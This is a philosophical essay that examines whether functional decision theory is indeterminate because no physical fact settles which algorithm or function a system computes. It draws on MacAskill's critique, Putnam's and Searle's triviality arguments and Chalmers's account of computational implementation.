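# Which algorithm does an agent run? An indeterminacy objection to functional decision theory

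## What does functional decision theory ask an agent to imagine?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory. It treats an agent's choice as the output of a mathematical function, her decision function, which takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She should choose as if she were fixing the function's output wherever it is computed, whether in her own head, in the head of a twin who reasons exactly as she does, or in a good predictor's model of her. FDT therefore depends on claims about which function a physical thing computes. Some philosophers deny that physical facts settle such claims, and if they are right, it is unclear what FDT recommends.

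### Two dilemmas

The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has gone, and the agent may now take both boxes or only box B. Fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on what the agent should do, as the statistician Radford Neal remarks in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026).

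The other case is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. (The dollars stand for whatever the agent values, so a second thousand is worth as much to her as the first.)

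Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best. The prediction is in the past and the twin is in another room, so nothing she does now can change either. Let p be her probability that box B is full. Taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she takes both. The same calculation, with p as the probability that the twin cooperates, favours defection by $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells her to choose the act with the highest expected payoff, using probabilities conditional on that act. Given that she takes one box, box B is 99% likely to be full, so taking one box is worth $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 here, evidently a slip.) Given that she takes both, her expected payoff is $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box. She also cooperates with her twin,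 because her cooperation would be strong evidence that the twin cooperates too.

### The variable that the agent sets

FDT agrees with EDT about both acts, but its method is much closer to CDT's. Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. She starts with a model of her situation. Some of its variables stand for physical matters, such as her act, the prediction and the contents of box B. Others stand for mathematical matters, such as the sum of two numbers, and one of these is the output of her own decision function, which she does not yet know. She sets this variable to "one box", works out what else in the model changes as a result, and notes how good the outcome would be. Then she does the same for "two boxes". She outputs whichever setting gives the better outcome, and her body acts accordingly.

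Yudkowsky and Soares's equation (4) puts this formally:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of E[ V | do( ⌜FDT(P, G, x)⌝ = a ) ]

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it, x is what she has observed, A is the set of acts open to her, and V is the value of the outcome. E stands for expected value, and "argmax" picks out the act for which it is highest. The corner marks (an underline in the original) enclose the name of a variable in her model, and that name includes her beliefs and observations. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a value, recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. So the agent should choose the act a with the highest expected value on the supposition that her decision function, given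 her model and observations, returns a.

This involves some self-reference, because the model contains a variable for the output of the procedure that consults the model. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the self-reference as harmless. Fiona needs only a name for the output, not its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to construct data that contain accurate representations of themselves. CDT's equation has nearly the same form. The main difference is that the CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act, while Fiona sets the variable for a logical fact about her function.

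In Newcomb's problem Fiona's graph has an arrow from the function's output to her act and another from the output to the prediction, which in turn fixes the contents of box B. If she sets the output to "one box", the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99, and the expected value is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

If she sets it to "two boxes", that probability falls to 0.01, and the expected value is

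0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So she takes one box. She thinks it makes no sense to imagine acting differently while holding fixed an accurate forecast of her act, but she does not believe that her choice sends anything back in time to the predictor. The comparison is even simpler with her twin. She imagines either that both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each or that both defect and get $1,000 each, so she cooperates.

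This result depends on the arrow in Fiona's graph from the function's output to the prediction. Without it, the probability that box B is full would be the same p under both suppositions, taking both boxes would be better by $1,000, and FDT would recommend what CDT recommends. Similarly, without an arrow to her twin's act, Fiona would defect to gain $1,000. Equation (4) does not determine when such an arrow belongs in the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares use a separate notion for that, which they explain with the example of calculators.

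### Computing the same function

A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with an output. Addition, for example, pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a function. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the function or algorithm that people say it computes. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of course notes, briefly describes the neuroscientist David Marr's example of a cash register. The function is addition. The algorithm adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine. Wires and transistors implement it. An old register might implement the same algorithm with toothed wheels. A shopkeeper who starts at 6288 and counts up 1048 times computes the same function with a different algorithm.

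If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both adding 6288 and 1048, someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 as well. She cannot be certain, since a cosmic ray may have upset a circuit, but the inference is good even if the machines differ in design. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours "subjunctively depend" on that function. They argue that the agreement doesn't require a common cause, such as the history that calculators on Earth largely share, because calculators built on different sides of the universe by species that discovered arithmetic independently would also agree.

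They count causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever her calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Mere correlation is not dependence. Suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Neither colour depends on the other, and no function that both machines compute determines the colour of either.

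This also separates FDT from EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, an arterial lesion causes a love of smoking and, independently, lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refrains, at least on the standard formulation, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Fiona smokes. The lesion doesn't compute anything about what she will decide, so her graph has no arrow from her function's output to the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares think the dilemma is badly confused, because it requires an agent who is ignorant of her own desires, and they keep it only for its history, but it does show how the arrows affect an agent's choice.

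Fiona is justified in drawing an arrow to something outside her own body because it is "computing the same function" as she is. In the twin dilemma this justification is straightforward, since both prisoners are described as implementing one decision function. It is looser in the predictor's case. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the predictor does not literally implement Fiona's function. The predictor has an accurate representation of it, which might be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and they treat this representation as a kind of twin inside the predictor's mind.

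How the predictor works therefore matters. Neal argues that only a simulation of the chooser's thoughts could make predictions nearly perfect, but he also describes feasible predictors who do moderately well by exploiting statistical patterns. Such a predictor might use age and school grades. Her forecasts would then be correlated with Fiona's choice without depending on Fiona's function, so it seems that Fiona should leave out the arrow and take both boxes. Neal also recommends taking both boxes against statistical predictors, but he does so as a defender of CDT. He recommends taking one box against a simulator, for a reason that does not rely on subjunctive dependence. If the simulation is conscious, as a functionalist about the mind would expect, the chooser cannot tell whether she is the simulation, and if she is, her choice may still cause box B to be filled.

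### An impossible supposition and a missing method

Fiona's two suppositions cannot both be possible, because logic determines what a function returns on a given input. If hers returns "one box", there is no possible world in which it returns "two boxes" on the same input, just as there is none in which 6288 and 1048 make 7337. Philosophers call a supposition of something logically impossible a counterpossible, and there is no satisfactory account of how to reason from one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may well be contradictions. It would not help Fiona to ask what would happen if she used some other function, because she would still have to imagine the predictor predicting her choice as though her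 actual function behaved like the substitute.

Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any sentence of logic or mathematics and adjusts the agent's beliefs to a scenario in which the sentence is true, but they do not know how to define one. Equation (4) avoids the need for it by taking the graph G as an input, just as CDT takes a causal graph. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for the other dependencies that FDT requires. They call this gap "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory, and say it is not yet clear whether Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution. A later restatement, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), also requires that the agent's model already represent which variables depend on decision procedures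 and which procedures are correlated with one another.

The main journal article on the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), relies just as heavily on sameness of function. It bases FDT on "multiple implementations of the same mathematical function", whose results are identical for logical rather than causal reasons. The conference version, which has the same title (Soares and Levinstein 2017), works through the case behind that title. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He predicted yesterday which city she would be in, he must go to the city he predicted, and he never errs. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she survives (which is worth $1,000 to her) only if he goes to the other city. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her act, so the surer she is that she will stay, the better fleeing looks,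 and the surer she is that she will flee, the better staying looks. An FDT agent imagines Death in Damascus if her algorithm outputs "stay", and in Aleppo, with herself a dollar poorer, if it outputs "flee", so she stays. She is entitled to vary Death's location with her output because he is said to run, as a subroutine, "a copy or near copy" of her decision procedure.

Soares and Levinstein admit that "near copy" needs a theory of similarity between algorithms and that no full theory exists, but they think it is clear enough what depends on what in the problems they discuss. They also switch between "function" and "algorithm", although the shopkeeper's counting shows that these are different things.

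Two agents can share a decision procedure without sharing a whole mind. Two strangers who face the same simple game may both notice its structure, do the same short calculation and act alike, even though neither could guess what the other would draw if asked. For cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, it is enough that the parts of their thinking that make the decision match. An FDT agent therefore has to distinguish that part from the rest of her thinking before she can look for it in anyone else's.

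## What is the objection that no fact settles which algorithm an agent runs?

FDT requires Fiona to know what else computes her decision function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 September 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is no such fact for her to know. In his view, whether a predictor ran her algorithm depends on how someone chooses to read the symbols the predictor's simulation produces, and no reading is the correct one. MacAskill apologized that the critique was sloppier than a philosophy paper. The objection takes up one short section of it, and critics were still repeating the objection in 2026.

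### The argument in steps

MacAskill does not number his premises, but the argument seems to run as follows.

1. FDT tells an agent to take account of a correlation between her choice and another event if both come from the same algorithm, and to ignore it if it is a mere correlation.
2. A physical process runs a particular algorithm only under some interpretation of its inputs and outputs.
3. Nothing objective makes one interpretation correct and its rivals incorrect.
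4. So no objective fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm (from 2 and 3).
5. Even a predictor's simulation of the agent therefore runs her algorithm under one interpretation and a different algorithm under another.
6. FDT recommends taking one box if the simulation runs her algorithm, and both boxes if it does not.
7. So no fact settles what FDT recommends, even against a predictor who simulates the agent.

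Defenders of FDT, such as Soares and Levinstein, accept something close to premise 1. MacAskill writes about algorithms, but his argument depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, so it applies equally to functions. He also thinks a looser standard would not help, because the same problem would arise for any account of when two processes run similar algorithms, or of when one algorithm's output depends on another's. He does not argue for this separately.

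MacAskill supports premises 2 and 3 with an example. He describes a foreign calculator that is just like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Given 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one –7336. Given 5 – 8, the ordinary one displays –3 and the foreign one 3. If the sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. But if people there use a minus sign on a display to mark positive numbers, and its absence to mark negative ones, both calculators do the same arithmetic and differ only in notation. MacAskill concludes that there are two physical processes and no deeper fact about whether they "really" run the same algorithm.

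The second reading reverses the sign on the display but not on the keys, which is a slightly odd convention. If the foreigners reversed it everywhere, an unsigned 6288 on the keys would mean –6288. The machine would then take –6288 and –1048 and return 7336, so it would be negating sums after all. Someone who insisted on reading a symbol the same way in the input and the output would therefore have a reason to say that the calculators run different algorithms. But that is a rule for how people read the symbols, and MacAskill could reply that nothing inside the machine requires them to follow it.

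### Too few answers or too many

MacAskill's section makes two claims. The interpretation claim, which combines premises 2 and 3, is that a process runs no particular algorithm until someone interprets its inputs and outputs. The many-algorithms claim is that one process runs very many algorithms at once. It comes up when he considers how Yudkowsky and Soares might respond. He says their best response would be a convincing account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm. Philosophers have done a good deal of work on that subject, but he doubts that it will help. On most accounts, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping takes its physical states to the algorithm's computational states, and there can be many such mappings.

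These claims would damage FDT in different ways. If the interpretation claim is true, there is no answer to whether Fiona's graph should have an arrow from her function's output to the prediction. If the many-algorithms claim is true, there is an answer, and the arrow may well belong there, but so do a great many other arrows. Fiona would have to suppose that everything with the right structure changes along with her choice, including, in MacAskill's example, some part of the US economy.

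The claims are also in tension. If the existence of a mapping is enough, then the foreign calculator does in fact both add and negate sums, and the two calculators do share an algorithm. FDT would then give definite, though possibly absurd, advice. A defender therefore needs an account that excludes the stray mappings without depending on an interpreter. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, agrees that a successful account must not count every process as running so many algorithms. The many-algorithms claim goes back to earlier arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. The interpretation claim can be tested directly on Newcomb's problem.

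### A simulation that prints French

A commenter under MacAskill's post granted that FDT is indeterminate but rejected the calculators as an example because they are isomorphic. A reversible relabelling of the outputs turns one calculator's function into the other's, much as if one of them used a different numbering system. If FDT is stated in terms of isomorphic algorithms, it doesn't need to settle whether they are "the same". Suppose that Fiona's simulation prints "une boîte" or "deux boîtes". She can still compare the case in which she outputs "one box" and it prints "une boîte" with the case in which she outputs "two boxes" and it prints "deux boîtes", and the first case is better.

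We can check this with the payoffs from the earlier version of Newcomb's problem. Let L(a) be the label that the simulation prints if Fiona's function returns the act a, and let R be the predictor's rule, which maps each printed label to a full or an empty box. If Fiona sets her output to a, the state of box B is R(L(a)), apart from the predictor's 1% error. The labels affect the expected values only through R(L(a)), so if L changes and R changes to compensate, the expected values stay the same.

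| Simulation | Label printed if Fiona takes one box | Label that leads the predictor to fill box B | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | "one box" | "one box" | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| French | "une boîte" | "une boîte" | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Labels swapped, rule swapped to match | "two boxes" | "two boxes" | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Labels swapped, rule unchanged | "two boxes" | "one box" | $10,000 | $991,000 |

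In the third row, the simulation has its labels reversed, like the foreign calculator. It prints "two boxes" exactly when the agent it simulates takes one box. The predictor knows this and fills box B when she reads "two boxes". Nothing changes for Fiona, who takes one box.

In the last row, the predictor fills box B when it reads "one box", unaware that the labels are swapped. If Fiona takes one box, box B is full only when the process misfires, so her expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. If she takes both, it is 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. FDT now recommends both boxes because the physical arrangement that fills box B has changed. This is a different problem from Newcomb's, not the same problem under another interpretation, because the million now usually goes to people who take both boxes. An observer who had never heard of algorithms could discover the difference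 by watching who gets the million, and CDT and EDT would also recommend both boxes.

MacAskill needs a case in which the advice changes while the physical arrangement stays the same. The third row would be such a case if Fiona concluded that the simulation computes a different function because it prints a different word from hers, and so deleted the arrow from her graph. She would then take both boxes. But this reads "the same function" more strictly than Yudkowsky and Soares do, since they already allow an arrow to a predictor who has only an accurate representation of Fiona's function. Even if the function with swapped labels is a different function, the two are logically linked, because it returns "two boxes" whenever hers returns "one box". The calculators are linked in the same way. Anyone who knows what one displays for a sum knows what the other displays, whichever way the foreigners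 read the sign. So the example doesn't support MacAskill's belief that dependence between different algorithms is just as indeterminate, and premise 6 fails for relabellings of this simple kind.

The reply takes L for granted, but L covers two cases, and only one will occur. Suppose Fiona takes one box and her simulation prints "une boîte". The reply also relies on the claim that the simulation would have printed "deux boîtes" if her function had returned the other act. That seems safe enough for a working simulation. But a coin is also lying heads up on the predictor's desk, and someone could let heads stand for "one box" and tails for "two boxes", which is just as reversible a relabelling. Isomorphism by itself gives no reason to draw an arrow to either the simulation or the coin, so a defender who relies on it still faces the many-algorithms claim.

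The commenter argues for choosing the interpretation that is relevant to the problem at hand. Fiona and her simulation differ in weight, power consumption and speed, but none of these differences affects what is in the boxes. This is an early form of what later writers call pragmatic FDT, the view that the decision problem determines which description to use. The commenter also mentions a prisoner's dilemma against an almost identical copy, which raises a different difficulty because there may be no relabelling that turns one player's function into the other's.

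### Three neighbouring objections

MacAskill also points out that FDT lacks a theory of counterpossibles. When he tries to imagine that 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336, he imagines either radically different laws of nature or a world in which every proposition is true, and neither helps Fiona choose a box. This difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on which algorithm each physical thing runs, because Fiona would know where her function is computed but still not know how to suppose that it returns something else.

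Another of MacAskill's objections is that most predictors would not simulate anyone. They might know that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people to take both, or they might paint a box in the chooser's favourite colour. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, although Yudkowsky and Soares had used the appeal of taking one box to motivate it. This objection requires it to be a fact that such predictors are not running the chooser's algorithm, and there is no such fact if the indeterminacy objection is right. MacAskill can therefore use the two objections only as alternatives, and he introduces the indeterminacy objection as one that stands even if the earlier ones are set aside.

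He also complains that FDT's advice changes abruptly. In a series of cases that begins with a mere physical cause, like the smoking lesion, and ends with a full predictor, a tiny physical change must at some point switch the advice from taking both boxes to taking one. One commenter replied that choices often change this way, as when a traveller suddenly switches to the more expensive of two hotels after its price has fallen by tiny steps. His complaint is about a sharp boundary between the cases where FDT recommends one box and those where it recommends two, whereas the indeterminacy objection says there is no fact about where any such boundary lies.

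### How later writers restated it

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, covered the critique in January 2020. It said that FDT relies on telling when someone runs a similar algorithm, or is "logically correlated" with the agent, but that "there's no such crisp concept". The newsletter's writer agreed that there was none yet, but expected the intuitive concept to matter in roughly the way that FDT suggests. The lack of a crisp concept would be a problem for anyone who wanted to program FDT into a machine or define the correct act in principle, but not for someone who uses the theory to think more clearly about how to reason. This objection is weaker than MacAskill's because someone may yet make the concept precise, whereas on his view there is nothing objective for a definition to capture.

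The blogger Bentham's Bulldog returned to the stronger version of the objection in June 2026, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay reproduces the calculator example and adds that matching outputs can't establish that two systems run the same algorithm, because FDT distinguishes a shared algorithm from even a perfect correlation. Without a test for this or a theory of counterpossibles, the essay argues, FDT is only "a collection of suggestions".

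Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox. Two people are psychologically identical until they face each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and one of them defects. The other should apparently defect too. But then they seem to be running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they have acted differently and so run different algorithms, which means she should defect. Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that she does not react to her twin's choice, because one might object that she cannot be running her twin's algorithm if she does, and asks which act she has most objective reason to choose.

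This reasoning lets whether the two algorithms are the same depend on which act the agent is considering, but an FDT agent keeps her graph fixed while she compares acts. If identical minds with identical inputs must choose alike, the arrow to her twin's act belongs in the graph whichever act she considers, and cooperating is better by $999,000. If both defect, both have chosen badly by FDT's standard, and no regress follows. The paradox arises only if two people can match in every psychological respect and still choose differently. In that case, their shared past does not establish that they compute the same function, and it is fair to ask what would.

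One reader answered the essay with a test that counts the two calculators as running the same algorithm, because knowing one's output helps someone work out the other's. The test is useful only when the calculation is hard enough for that knowledge to help, but it applies to an agent who is still deliberating, because she does not yet know her own output.

The same reader then gave an example to show that the test does not rest on statistics. An agent sits in a red room and runs on a program in the language C. Her twin sits in a blue room and runs on a program in "c", which is C with upper and lower case swapped. She supposes that FDT cooperates in her situation, which means there is a record of the steps by which it does so. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, the record is still valid, and it shows that FDT also cooperates for someone in a blue room facing an opponent in a red one.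 She can prove that translating a program from C into c never changes its behaviour, so her twin cooperates too. If she supposes instead that FDT defects, the same reasoning leads to mutual defection, so she cooperates.

This answers the foreign calculator better than an appeal to isomorphism alone, because a proof now connects the two agents' outputs and nobody has to decide what the symbols mean. But the proof is about programs, and its premise is that one prisoner runs on a certain text in C and the other on a certain text in c. Anyone who accepts the interpretation claim will ask what makes that true of two physical prisoners.

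## Do Putnam's and Searle's arguments make every object a copy of the agent?

Putnam and Searle used their versions of the many-algorithms claim to argue against the theory that a mind is a kind of program. If a rock runs every program, and running the right program is enough to have a mind, then rocks have minds. FDT isn't about which things have minds, but by the same argument every rock would compute Fiona's decision function, as her twin does. Her graph would then need an arrow to every rock.

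### The simple mapping account

Both arguments start from a natural account of implementation, which Paul Schweizer defends in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* and calls the simple mapping account. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if some mapping takes its physical states to the computation's states so that the physical changes match the computation's steps. Schweizer likes the account because it adds nothing to the mathematical theory of computation. It also puts no limit on the materials, so beer cans arranged on a roll of toilet paper could run the same program as an electronic circuit.

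The account seems to make implementation objective. Mark Sprevak points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012) that whether a suitable mapping exists doesn't depend on what anyone believes or whether anyone looks for it. On this reading, MacAskill's interpretation claim is false, because his foreign calculator computes something even if nobody reads its display. But suitable mappings are very easy to find.

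### Seven minutes in the life of a rock

Putnam's proof, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), is about finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite list of states and a table of which state follows which. His example has no inputs or outputs and two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other, so over seven steps it runs ABABABA. He argues that any ordinary object, such as a rock, goes through the same sequence between 12:00 and 12:07. David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out the proof in detail before criticizing it.

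The proof needs one physical premise, that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. A total state is the rock's complete physical condition. Putnam argues that radiation and gravity from natural clocks constantly reach the rock and leave it slightly different at each moment. Chalmers accepts this premise for the sake of argument.

We divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of total states the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, let s2 be the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. Since no total state recurs, no two sets overlap, and at every moment the rock is in exactly one of them. Let the physical state a be "in s1, s3, s5 or s7", and let b be "in s2, s4 or s6". We map a to A and b to B. We check the result in the table, whose last column repeats the check for a three-state automaton that cycles through C, D and E.

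| Minute starting | Set the rock is in | State of the two-state automaton | State of the three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | C |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | D |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | E |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | C |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | D |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | E |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | C |

All six transitions are correct in both columns, though the rock has only one history. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. We work out its run on paper, write its states in order beside s1, s2 and the rest, and group the sets that have the same letter.

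The groups look contrived, since s1 and s3 have nothing in common except the letter someone assigned them. Chalmers does not rest his case on this, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule such groups out, although accounts that add simplicity or cost try to draw one. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change their meaning over time. Putnam uses the clock only to pick out sets of physical conditions, and the members of each set then stay fixed.

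### What the proof shows about functions

Fiona's decision function has inputs and outputs, so an automaton without them is not much like it. Putnam recognized that we are less free in mapping inputs and outputs than in mapping internal states. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that a system implements every automaton that shares its outward behaviour.

That is still a surprising claim. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero for every input with one that works out at length whether its input is prime, then outputs zero either way. The two machines have the same outward behaviour, so if Putnam is right, the first also implements the second's primality test.

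In FDT's terms, these machines compute the same function by different algorithms. Putnam's restricted claim would therefore mean that there are facts about which function a system computes, but not about which algorithm it runs. This was a serious problem for a theory of mind, because it made having a mind only a matter of behaving in the right way. In *Online Papers*, Peter Godfrey-Smith describes his 2009 article on triviality arguments as examining a similar dilemma, in which a functional description of a complex system is either trivially true of it or only a description of its behaviour. It would matter little to FDT if nothing settled the steps between input and output, because Yudkowsky and Soares base subjunctive dependence on a shared function, but it would matter more to anyone who wants "the same algorithm" to mean more than "the same function".

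It is less clear that requiring the right outward behaviour excludes the rock. If the inputs must be light from two boxes and the outputs must be movements of a hand, the rock does not compute Fiona's function, but neither does the predictor's simulation, which has no eyes or hands. A defender of FDT therefore has to allow encoded inputs and outputs. A critic can then say that the rock's state at 12:00 encodes Fiona's beliefs and its state at 12:06 encodes "one box". Also, the variable in equation (4) is the output of her function on one particular input. A single run on a fixed input receives no further input, so a critic can treat it as an automaton without inputs and apply Putnam's stronger result.

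### Searle's wall

In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall also runs every other program, including any that the brain runs.

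Searle returned to the argument in a 1992 book. Sprevak's version uses Microsoft Word as the program, and he adds that a typical wall contains more than 10^25 atoms, all in motion. Searle thinks that with so much motion, some pattern in the wall is almost certain to match the program. Sprevak notes that a sceptic may fairly ask Searle to show that one does. Putnam meets this demand in his proof by constructing the mapping, for small objects as well as walls.

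Searle did not think the wall example mattered much. He thought a stricter definition of computation, perhaps one that required causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude it. His deeper claim was that something is a computer only relative to someone who treats it as one. He compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor is defined by the physical effect it produces, which limits what it can be made of. But anything can be a computer if its states can stand for 0s and 1s, and whether they do is up to an observer. Searle wrote that computational states are "assigned to the physics". MacAskill's interpretation claim, made 29 years later, is essentially the same. If Searle is right, no better definition of implementation will answer the claim.

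Schweizer reaches a similar conclusion from a much weaker premise than Searle's. He assumes only that a physical system has more than one computational interpretation, and leaves open whether the wall runs WordStar. For example, a machine built to compute "or" computes "and" if its user swaps the meanings of 0 and 1. Once there are two interpretations, he argues, there is no fact about which computation the machine is "actually" performing, so the computation is not an intrinsic property of the machine.

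Even if a machine performs several computations, there may still be a fact about whether it performs each one. Chalmers holds that most systems implement several automata and that an observer may choose which to talk about, but that it is an objective matter whether a given automaton describes the system correctly. Schweizer comes close to granting this when he compares computers to tables. Human practices determine what counts as a table, but a particular object either meets the criteria or doesn't.

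FDT only requires that the predictor's machine compute Fiona's decision function. If it does, the arrow from that function to the machine stays in her graph, even if the machine also computes many other functions. Fiona therefore doesn't need a single correct description of the machine, but she does need a standard for implementation that the machine meets and Searle's wall does not.

### States the rock was never in

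Chalmers proposes such a standard: the mapping must hold for what the system would do as well as for what it did. If a physical state p stands for A, and A leads to B, then the system must go from p to a state that stands for B, however it got into p. Putnam's rock fails this standard in two ways.

One failure concerns the transitions that did occur. The rock went from a to b at 12:01, but a passing lorry might have put it into a total state that belongs to neither group. Putnam argues that a mathematically omniscient being could deduce the rock's next state from its present one, but he also gives this being the conditions at the rock's boundary throughout the following minute. Chalmers objects that the being is not entitled to that information. If being in a causes the rock to enter b, the being should be able to predict b without being told what will strike the rock later.

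The other failure concerns transitions that did not occur. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which lead to each other. A run that begins in A never reaches them, so Putnam's recipe pairs them with nothing in the rock. Even if we choose physical conditions to stand for C and D, we have no reason to expect that a rock in the first would move to the second. Putnam has matched the automaton's trace, which is the list of states it goes through on one run, but not the rest of its table.

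Putnam had already replied to a related demand by objecting that claims about what would have happened depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that he requires the transition to be lawful in the ordinary sense, occurring in all or most circumstances in which the system is in that state, so he doesn't need to identify the most similar world. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) gives up Putnam's full conclusion and defends the weaker one that every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program over a finite period. An agent's choice is the end of a single run, so it matters for FDT whether matching a trace is enough.

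### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his own condition is still too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part with many possible settings that stays wherever someone puts it, such as a mark scratched on a rock. The object is in state [i, j] when the clock is in its ith state and the dial is at setting j.

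We can label the object's states to match the automaton with states A, B, C and D. With the dial at 1, we label [1,1] as A, [2,1] as B, [3,1] as A, and so on. With the dial at 2, we label [1,2] as C, [2,2] as D, [3,2] as C, and so on. If the dial is in fact at 1, the object alternates between A and B, but if the dial had been at 2, the object would reliably have alternated between C and D. Every row of the automaton's table therefore corresponds to a true claim about what the object would do. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, provided that the clock never runs out of new states. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because their states can only follow one another in fixed sequences, and a clock can match any fixed sequence.

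The construction is harder for automata with inputs, because the same state can lead to different successors. Chalmers finds that it still works if the object records every input it receives. Each sequence of inputs then leaves the object in a different condition, and we can label each condition with the state the automaton would have reached. So a machine that always outputs zero implements the prime-tester if it has a dial and a record of its inputs. Chalmers remarks that two people who behave alike would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial in her pocket. He calls the result counterintuitive but does not try to avoid it for automata of this type.

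### States with parts

His solution is to use a combinatorial-state automaton instead. Each of its states is a list of values for separate parts, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape, and the table specifies how the next value of each part depends on the present values of the others. To implement one, a physical system must have a distinct region for each part, and its transitions must match the table for every combination of values. Three parts with two values each have eight combinations, and a hundred such parts have about 10^30.

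This defeats the earlier tricks. If each of three regions has its own record of the inputs, the first region's next condition doesn't depend on what the other two contain, but the automaton's table will almost always make the first part depend on the others. The mapping works only if every region records the contents of all three. Each record then at least triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is at least 5 × 10^47 times its original length. Chalmers points out that such a system would soon outgrow the known universe. So the remaining false implementations are logically possible, but no rock or wall is one of them.

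Chalmers would still like to exclude them, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. He also admits that his rule of one region per part may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place as space becomes free, so no single region holds it. This matters to FDT because a predictor may well run her simulation on such a computer. If we drop the rule, a system needs no more structure than it would for the simpler automata, and the clock and dial qualify again. FDT therefore needs a rule that includes the computer but still excludes the rock.

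Schweizer objects that the causal condition is too strict. When a person works through a program with pencil and paper, they write down lines of symbols, and no line causes the next. Yudkowsky and Soares let the predictor use scratch paper, so the condition would remove an arrow that they want in Fiona's graph. Chalmers can answer this objection because he counts the person as part of what connects the marks. If one line had been different, the person would have written a different line below it.

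In another of Schweizer's examples, someone follows the rules only when a coin lands heads, and it lands heads every time. Schweizer says this person has carried out the computation, although nothing guaranteed it, but Chalmers's condition implies otherwise. Proponents of FDT have some reason to agree with Schweizer here. If Fiona knows that every toss came up heads, she can reason that the rules determined what the person wrote, and that the person would have written something else if the rules had led to a different answer. She needs the prediction to follow her function on this occasion, which can happen by luck.

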